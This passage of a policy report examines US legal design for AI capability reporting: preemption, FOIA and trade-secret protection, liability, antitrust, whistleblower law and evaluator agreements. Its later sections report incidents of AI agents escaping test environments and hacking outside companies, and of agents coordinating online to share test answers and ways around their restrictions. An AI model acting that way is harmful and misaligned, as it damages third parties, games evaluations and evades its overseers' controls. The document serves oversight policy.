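The FRONTIER Act would override state requirements on incident reporting, auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The earlier draft's override was broader but would have lasted only three years.

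Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* defends a single national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but concludes that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws with a federal version that courts might strike down.

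The critics are right that state duties could end before federal ones begin. If state duties ended when the President signed the bill and the federal rule took as long as the one under the 2022 act, companies would not have to report to anyone for more than four years. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

California law also allows a way to avoid duplicate reports in the state without a federal override. The state's Office of Emergency Services can recognize a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that complies with the federal requirement then satisfies the state's as well. Sponsors could write the federal duty to meet that standard, but this would not settle the wider disagreement about who should regulate frontier AI.

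Executive action can do little about state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but a President cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

### Constitutional limits on compelled reports

A developer could argue that a compulsory report violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked two California reporting requirements on that ground. One required social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). The other required online businesses to assess, in reports available to the state, whether their services might expose children to harmful material (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). In both cases the court objected that companies had to express opinions about other people's speech.

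A capability report mostly describes how a product performed in a test. Courts have generally allowed the government to require factual, uncontroversial information about commercial products, although they disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising. Keeping the reports confidential also helps the government's case. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court did not object to requiring an investment manager to report its holdings to a regulator in confidence.

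A well-drafted reporting duty would therefore probably survive a court challenge. It should cover test results, the method used and the precautions taken. Clauses are riskier if they require judgments, as one in Moran's bill does for a capability's suspected implications for national security, or if they make companies publish risk assessments. A severability clause would keep the confidential reporting duty in force if a court struck down a public one.

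The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large domestic cash transactions, partly because the banks had taken part in those transactions. Developers would likewise be reporting on tests they run. Courts also enforce agency subpoenas that are relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's authority.

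Inspection powers need more care because the Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that a hotel cannot be punished for refusing to show police its guest records until it has had a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Moran's bill would let Commerce inspect a developer's records, with fines of up to $2 million a day for violations. It offers a hearing before any fine, but it should also stop fines from accruing while a court considers a good-faith objection. Otherwise a developer might give up a valid objection because testing it could cost $60 million a month.

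### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Committees could subpoena documents such as the unpublished testing framework without passing a law.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. It also finds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so members of Congress have little reason to think voters chose a particular AI policy. Trump can still veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

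The current bills also expire with this Congress in early January. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them and could fix the triggers when they do. The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsorship should help it survive the change of majority. The override of state laws may not last in its present form, because Trahan had already faced considerable opposition over it, according to Roll Call.

### Legislating now or waiting for better definitions

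The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for caution in its comments on a proposed federal framework. Experts do not agree on how to measure loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, or even a model's ability to help with weapons. The framework attached duties and liability to "severe risk" without defining it, and left CAISI to develop the measurements later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute cites the 2022 act, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

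A cautious alternative is to work on the definitions first. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, run a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a broader hub, mandated by Congress, that would take reports of AI incidents from companies, researchers and the public. Either could test terms for use in a later reporting law. But records of flaws and incidents would contain little information about capabilities that had not yet caused a failure.

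Waiting for better definitions would also delay compulsory reports. If Congress waited two years and an agency then took as long as CISA has under the 2022 act, the reports would begin in 2033 or later. By then, models will probably have changed more than anyone writing a definition today could anticipate, so waiting might not even produce a better definition.

The strength of the objection depends on what the law uses the definition for. If a poorly defined term determines whether the government can halt a training run, a mistake could cost a company billions of dollars or let a dangerous run continue. A mistake would waste only some staff time if the term just determines whether a company must send a confidential report. Congress could therefore pass a narrow reporting law now and take longer to consider the power to stop a model. The reporting law could tie its trigger to developers' published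 thresholds and require the office to review the definitions every year.

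## Protecting companies that report

A law can make a developer file a report, but the developer still decides how candid to be about an ambiguous test result. Under a voluntary system, it can choose not to report. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of trade secrets, damage to their reputations and action by regulators. A company's lawyers would also worry about private lawsuits, antitrust claims and the loss of legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court.

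### Public-records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must release records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person or company. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as protecting information whose release could harm a company's competitive position, which was the usual test until 2019.

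In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court replaced the test that required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received from food stamps, and the Court sided with the stores. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

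Most developers' capability reports should pass this test, because developers keep results for unreleased models private and the coordinator can print an assurance of confidentiality on its reporting form. The Court did not decide whether information stays confidential without an assurance, so the form should include one from the start.

Exemption 4 still has gaps. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that possible commercial consequences are not enough to make information "commercial", so an academic's test result may not qualify. CAISI's own tests of a model produce government information, so it might need a different exemption to withhold the results. Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably expects release to cause harm, unless another law forbids the release.

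Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act gives firmer protection. It covers records that another statute specifically keeps secret. If Congress passed that statute after October 2009, its text must cite the exemption, as the 2015 information-sharing act and the 2022 act on cyber incidents both do. An executive order, regulation or contract cannot create this protection.

A coordinator in the Commerce Department could use two existing statutes to keep reports confidential. The confidentiality rule in Section 705 probably qualifies under Exemption 3, which would protect compulsory reports from disclosure. The second statute lets NIST sign cooperative research agreements with companies and bars it from disclosing their confidential business information. It also lets NIST withhold some results of the joint research for up to five years, which could cover CAISI's tests. But it might not protect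 a report submitted outside a joint project.

Neither exemption allows an agency to withhold records from Congress. A committee could subpoena capability reports and publish them. The coordinator could ask members to read the reports in a closed session but could not require them to.

### Trade secrets in government hands

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act adds that requirement. Under the Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed.

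Companies cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. But the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that they can use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing its confidential information, which gives the company time to go to court.

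A company has weaker remedies once its information has been disclosed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after guaranteeing by statute to protect them. It also held that the Trade Secrets Act is not such a guarantee. A new statute with an explicit guarantee would therefore give developers a better claim to compensation.

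The Trade Secrets Act could also limit what the coordinator can share. An official would need legal authority or the developer's consent to give confidential details of a model to an electricity company, for example. The reporting form could ask developers to consent to specified uses of their information, and Congress could authorize urgent warnings when a developer refuses.

None of these laws stops spies or hackers, so the safest course is to keep training methods and similar secrets out of routine reports. O'Brien and colleagues suggest telling companies explicitly that they need not provide such secrets.

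### Protected critical infrastructure information

The Department of Homeland Security runs a program that protects information that companies volunteer about the security of critical infrastructure. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024), the protection also covers the submitter's identity. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, the submitter must include a written statement asking for protection. The information is then exempt from public-records requests, and nobody can use it in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's consent, provided the submitter acted in good faith.

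A report that a model can attack the electricity grid would have a good chance of qualifying, because the U.S. Code's definition covers potential attacks on infrastructure and assessments of how well it could resist them. A report about a tool for designing viruses would be much harder to fit under that definition.

The program also covers only information submitted to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. CISA could offer this protection, but CAISI could not. The submission must be voluntary, which the U.S. Code defines as meaning that the department did not use its legal power to compel it. If Congress required developers to report to CISA, it would have to write equivalent protections into the new law.

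The government can still use protected information to issue public warnings, but the U.S. Code requires it to conceal the source and any business-sensitive details.

### The protections in the 2015 and 2022 acts

Congress wrote the 2015 information-sharing act for voluntary exchanges of cyber threat data, and the 2022 act mainly for mandatory reports of cyber incidents. O'Brien and colleagues recommend the 2015 act as the model for a law establishing a coordinator. The table compares the text of the two acts in the U.S. Code.

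| Protection | 2015 act | 2022 act |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Exempt from federal and state requests | Exempt from federal and state requests |
| Regulatory use | Governments may not use the data to regulate any company's lawful activities, with exceptions | Governments may not use information obtained only from a report to regulate the company that filed it, with exceptions |
| Lawsuits | No suit over sharing or receiving the data | No suit over filing a required report, and nobody can use the report as evidence |
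| Legal privilege | Sharing does not waive it | Reporting does not waive it |
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange threat data for cybersecurity purposes | No exemption |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

To get the 2015 act's protection from lawsuits, a company that sends data to the government electronically generally has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The President can designate another agency to run an additional process after giving Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation. Commerce would be eligible, but the act rules out the Defense Department and the NSA. A President could use executive action to extend this protection to reports sent to a coordinator in Commerce, but only for data that the act covers.

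The process also spreads information widely. Homeland Security must pass data to several other departments, automatically where possible, and can delay or filter the automated sharing only if the heads of all those departments agree. This makes sense for the internet address of an attacker's server but is a poor way to handle a detailed report on an unreleased model, which only a few specialists should see.

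### Whether a capability report is a cyber threat indicator

The 2015 act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, or the harm caused by an incident. The definition also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat.

Suppose a developer reports that its model found 40 flaws in the software that runs water plants, describes how the model exploited them, and adds that the model now works without human help. The flaws and methods are indicators, but the last statement describes an ability and may be the most important part of the report.

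The act defines a threat as an "action" on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized attempt to harm a system. The developer could argue that the ability is an attribute of a threat, but a model that has only completed an authorized test has arguably taken no such action. The act would much more easily cover a model that broke out of its test environment and entered another company's network.

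A test result about biological weapons would not normally qualify, however dangerous it was. Deception would qualify only if it involved something like a way to defeat a computer security control.

A cautious developer could split its report in two and send the flaws through the protected process, but the 2015 act would then not protect the developer for reporting the finding that most concerns the coordinator. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to update them, for example to cover attempts to copy a model through distillation.

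### The 2015 act's lapses and current status

Congress originally set the act to expire on September 30, 2025. It lapsed until a stopgap spending law revived it that November, then lapsed again briefly around the start of February 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts only those two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) refers to "a handful". The dates of the spending laws support the lower count.

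In September 2026 another stopgap extended the act to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, with the act still in force, House leaders released a bill that would fund the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the act again.

The Trump administration and members of both parties support a longer renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on government pressure to restrict online speech. Senator Maggie Hassan is expected to take over the committee in January. According to Roll Call, she has cosponsored a bill to extend the act through fiscal 2035. The bill's sponsor, Senator Gary Peters, also introduced a version that would have retroactively protected companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse.

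If the protections lapse, information that companies have already shared stays protected under the original act. Companies lose protection for anything they share during the lapse, unless Congress later restores it.

Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from taking part. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests a lapse would hurt an AI coordinator more than an established network, whose members already have contracts and habits to rely on. A new office would have to persuade almost every participant to join.

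### Regulatory action

No existing law stops an agency from using what it learns from a general capability report to regulate the developer. A President can order agencies not to do so where they have discretion, and an agency can put the restriction in a regulation. Only Congress can impose the restriction on state governments or change what other statutes require.

The 2015 act protects the lawful activities of any company, including one that someone else reported, while the 2022 act protects only the company that filed the report. This difference would have mattered in the Fable 5 case, where Commerce apparently acted on a tip from another company. If the 2015 act had covered the tip, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had no right to use it to impose export controls.

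If an AI law restricted how agencies could use all reports, an agency that learned from a rival or a researcher that a model was dangerous might be unable to act on the information. The restriction should therefore protect only the company that reports its own model, as the 2022 act does.

Protection is harder to design when CAISI tests the model after receiving a report. If agencies can use the test results freely, protecting the report itself gains the developer little, because the report led to the test. But if the law barred agencies from ever using those results, a developer could block regulation by reporting first.

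Congress could bar agencies from using a developer's report, or tests that followed from it, to fine the developer for past conduct. Agencies could still restrict the model under another law to prevent harm, but only after checking the danger themselves and giving the developer a chance to respond, except in emergencies.

The use restriction should also address criminal liability. O'Brien and colleagues warn that someone who prompts a model to produce nuclear secrets could face charges for receiving or mishandling them. The 2015 act offers little protection, because it allows the government to use shared data to prosecute espionage. An AI statute could protect authorized testers who follow security rules and report promptly, but not anyone who steals or sells secrets.

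### Private lawsuits and legal privilege

A developer could be sued over the report itself, for example by a business partner whose confidential information the report contained. It could also be sued over harm caused by the model, where the report would show that the company knew of the danger.

An agency cannot promise to prevent either kind of lawsuit. It can often refuse to let its staff testify, but the person suing can still demand the developer's own copy of the report. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act may help the developer if the government compelled the report under that act. Otherwise, Congress would have to pass a law to protect the developer.

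The 2022 act bars lawsuits based solely on a required report. It also keeps the report, and any drafts or other records created only to prepare it, out of court proceedings. The same protections apply to a company's answers when CISA first asks about an incident the company may have failed to report.

A company that shares its lawyer's analysis with the government can waive legal privilege, which lets others demand the analysis too. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have rejected "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show a document to the government and keep it privileged against everyone else. Some rejected it even when the government had signed a confidentiality agreement. Congress can change the rule, as it has for banks that give privileged material to their regulators.

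This problem is easier to avoid than most because privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. A developer can therefore report test results and leave out its lawyers' advice. The coordinator can help by not asking for legal conclusions.

### Antitrust claims

A developer that reports only to the government faces little antitrust risk, because antitrust law mainly targets agreements between companies and abuses of market power. The risk grows when rivals exchange results or agree on a response. Warning other developers to test for a certain capability is fairly safe, but if five companies agree to delay their next models, that could look like an agreement to limit competition.

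In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cyber threat information would not usually raise antitrust concerns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest similar guidance for AI, but they note that capability results may be more commercially sensitive. Even with such guidance, private companies could still sue for triple damages.

The antitrust exemption in the 2015 act stops such lawsuits, but it covers only cyber threat data and related assistance. It also excludes exchanges about "future competitive planning", which might include details of an unreleased model's abilities, especially if they revealed a release date.

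The executive branch could also use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Section 708 does not expire with the rest of the act, so it could support a standing agreement among AI developers.

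Approval under Section 708 is slow, however. The Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose, and the government must supervise the companies' meetings. A President could use Section 708 for planned cooperation, such as a joint defense against a known type of cyberattack, but Congress would need to provide a simpler exemption for urgent exchanges.

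### Information-sharing agreements

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, if Congress does not act, developers and agencies sign information-sharing and access agreements, which the Department of Homeland Security already uses. A developer would promise accurate, fully documented capability reports. In return, agencies would promise to keep the reports secure, use them only for agreed purposes and keep them from the developer's competitors. The agreement would also set out how to handle public-records requests and what happens after a breach, including immediate notice to the coordinator and an investigation.

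An agreement with a developer can be more specific than a general policy. For example, it could require the coordinator to consult the developer before sending test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau would have to sign too, because one agency's promise does not normally restrict another agency's legal powers.

A developer can enforce its agreement with an agency only if the agreement is a binding contract. Agencies often sign memoranda of understanding that create no enforceable duties. If an official with the necessary authority signs a binding contract and the agency breaches it, the developer can usually sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims, but it generally cannot get an order forcing the agency to comply. The developer would also have to prove how much money it lost, which is difficult when the harm is that a rival now understands its model better.

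The government could enforce the developer's obligations by suing or by ending any benefits the agreement provides. Third parties, including the developer's customers and employees, would normally have no right to enforce the agreement.

An agreement cannot override the Freedom of Information Act, bar lawsuits by third parties or prevent Congress from changing the law. It is still useful as evidence of the assurance of privacy discussed in *Argus Leader*. The best executive arrangement would probably combine a signed agreement with a regulation that restricts every office in the department.

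### The European inquiries

American protections would not bind foreign regulators, who can respond quickly to a disclosure, as events in 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI revealed that a system it was testing had escaped its test environment and hacked another technology company. Just over a week later, Anthropic disclosed that its systems had broken into three outside companies during tests earlier that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026).

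The next day, European Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

In another incident, which became public in September, thousands of OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 messages on a German website for programmers, where they exchanged answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying the EU was "looking into" the incident. OpenAI then filed an incident report with the EU.

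By October, Euronews had called the inquiry the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

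The outcome is uncertain because lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The relevant duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI had said that the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research model it had never released. It is also unclear when a company must report strange behavior that has caused no measurable harm.

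These inquiries followed public disclosures, so they do not show that a confidential report to a US office would reach Brussels. But a foreign regulator could ask the developer for a copy. The 2022 act keeps reports out of proceedings only before American courts and regulators, and a new statute could not bind European authorities to the same rule.

Congress could reduce the risk by barring the coordinator from sending abroad any report that identifies the developer, unless the developer agrees or the foreign government promises similar protection. An exception for imminent danger would let the government warn allies. The President could negotiate such promises without a new statute. A developer would still have to obey foreign reporting laws, and the US government should not suggest otherwise when it asks for a report.

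### Protecting the report without excusing negligence

Legal protection could help a careless company. A developer might report a dangerous capability, release the model anyway and then claim immunity when someone used it to cause harm. It might also attach embarrassing documents to its report to keep them out of court.

Refusing all protection also carries a risk, because company lawyers might advise staff not to run a test that could have worrying results, or not to write the results down. The public would then lose both the warning and the evidence.

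The 2022 act could serve as a model for meeting both concerns because it protects the report but not the conduct it describes. Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into hospital networks, reports the finding, and releases the model without fixing the problem. A criminal then uses the model against a hospital. Under a similar AI law, the hospital could not sue the developer for filing the report or use the report as evidence. It could still sue over the release and demand the original test results, internal emails and records of the release decision, because the developer did not create them solely for the report.

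An AI statute should state that attaching an existing document to a report does not protect that document. It should also deny protection to anyone who knowingly files a false report or leaves out important test results. A developer that makes an honest mistake should keep its protection.

Congress should be careful if it copies the clause of the 2015 act which provides that nothing in the act creates a duty for a company to act on a warning it receives. If an AI law had similar wording, a developer that ignored a researcher's report about its model might cite that wording as a defense. The AI law should add that existing duties of care still apply, so that a court can consider what the developer knew and what it did next.

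## Protecting employees, contracted evaluators and independent researchers

Legal protection for a company does not cover an engineer who reports after the company has decided not to. The engineer could lose their job, work visa and years of unsold shares. A contracted evaluator could be sued and lose future work. An independent researcher could be sued or, in rare cases, prosecuted. Different laws apply to each group, so a clause that protects employees will often leave evaluators and researchers unprotected.

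### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. But no federal law forbids a company to train a model that can hack into a power station. In the cyber case, the developer has done nothing illegal when its test first reveals the new ability, so an employee who calls the coordinator then is reporting a danger but no violation of the law.

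Government staff are better protected than company staff. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. It would protect a CAISI tester who reported that a model posed such a danger, but not a company engineer who did the same.

A law that required developers to report would narrow this gap but not close it. A developer that missed the deadline would be breaking the law, but Representative Moran's bill gives developers seven days to report, so an employee who went to the government on the second day would still have no violation to disclose.

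### The trade-secret immunity and the federal contractor rule

Congress added 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) to trade-secret law in 2016. It protects any individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, so it could help evaluators and researchers as well as employees. But the disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", which means the provision does not protect an employee who reports a dangerous test result without suspecting a violation.

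An employee can sometimes point to a suspected violation of law. For example, California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and an employee might suspect that the company has ignored its own. But the federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation, so an employee whose real concern is the danger may not be protected. The immunity also applies only to claims under trade-secret law. It does not stop an employer from dismissing the employee, and the text does not mention lawsuits for breach of contract.

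The federal contractor rule, 41 U.S.C. 4712, fits capability reports better. It bars federal contractors and grant recipients from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. No employment agreement can waive the protection. Most leading developers sell to the government, so many of their employees could probably use this rule or a similar one for defense contractors. The text does not expressly require the report to concern a model the government has bought, but a developer might argue that a law about contracts should be limited in this way, and a court might agree.

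The bigger difficulty is that the rule protects only reports made to certain recipients: Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, officials who oversee the contract, and company managers responsible for dealing with misconduct. A coordinator in CAISI would not normally be any of these. Until Congress adds the coordinator to the list, an employee would be safer reporting to an inspector general and asking them to forward the report to the coordinator.

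The remedy is also slow. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The employee may have to wait 210 days before going to court. The rule largely excludes work for intelligence agencies, which is another reason not to house the coordinator in the NSA.

### California's clauses and the federal bill

California's frontier AI law protects whistleblowers who report dangers as well as violations. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

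The clauses also forbid contracts that prevent these reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The California law defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator would not qualify, and a software engineer who comes across an alarming result while fixing something else may not either. The FRONTIER Act would override parts of the California law, so the Act's sponsors should state that the whistleblower clauses would remain in force.

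The main federal proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions in May 2025, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It was still in committee when PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, last recorded its status. Like the other AI bills, it expires when this Congress ends in early January.

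Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, compared the bill with good practice in other whistleblower laws. They support it and want Congress to strengthen it. Its main terms are:

- **Who:** current and former employees and independent contractors.
- **What:** violations of federal law connected with AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief is enough.
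- **To whom:** the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem.
- **Remedies:** reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.
- **Time limit:** six years from the retaliation, or three years from learning the key facts if that is later, up to a maximum of ten.

The bill would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses or non-disclosure agreements against people who make protected reports. Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the bill's wording about a failure to respond appropriately. Under that wording, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

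The wording suits an early warning office especially poorly because the coordinator needs the report in the first few days, before anyone can judge how well the company has responded. CAISI also might not count as a regulatory agency, since it does not regulate anyone, so the bill should name the coordinator as a recipient.

The remedies may also be weaker than they look. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, which leaves about $240,000 to $312,000 in cash. If a court excluded equity from back pay, double back pay for a year would be $480,000 to $624,000, roughly what the engineer had lost. The doubling would then compensate the engineer without penalizing the company, and it might not cover shares due in later years. Congress could fix this by explicitly including equity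 in back pay.

Many employees of AI companies also depend on their employer's visa sponsorship to stay in the United States. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing that sponsorship as retaliation and let the employee keep working while a complaint is pending. They would also presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of their report, as California already does in some employment cases.

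### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported the dismissals by October 2, and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organization.

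On October 9, OpenAI said it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not describe the information or the policies.

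The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he had heard that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

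EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the firings as a dispute over what employees may tell outside evaluators. The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reason to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator, but employees whose job is to talk to evaluators need to know the limits.

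Whistleblower law might not have helped the researchers even if their account is correct. METR is neither a government agency nor a manager at OpenAI, so the California clauses would probably not cover disclosures to it. Under Grassley's bill, the researchers could argue that METR was investigating on OpenAI's behalf, but they might lose. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting safety disclosures to an evaluator that the developer has engaged. A company could still require staff to use a secure channel.

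### What evaluators agree to keep secret

Developers share confidential information with evaluators who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which typically covers unreleased models, test results and conversations with staff. An NDA keeps trade secrets from rivals. It can also protect the public, since a published account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. An NDA becomes a problem when the same wording also bars evaluators from reporting confidentially to the government.

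Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

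Three weeks after that announcement, METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. The review came out on November 5, 113 days after the date it assessed, which is reasonable for a careful public review but far too slow for a warning.

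OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduced four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication or redact confidential information. Two of the evaluators have described their terms in detail.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months testing whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. But under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

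Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Within agreed limits | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
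| What the developer can remove | Narrow redactions; no veto | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | In the November review, whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to attest | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
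| Notable restriction | Redactions can cover evidence behind a finding | Staff conversations need attestation or independent proof | No publication of results on internal-only models |

Critics have focused on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's safety program falls far short. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators. By December 4, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too much for it to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

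Transluce's restriction on internal-only models matters most to a coordinator, because a warning is most useful before release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disputes there. The committee could then alert the government, but the terms Transluce has published do not require it to, or expressly allow Transluce to do so itself.

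### Whether a contract can bar a report to the government

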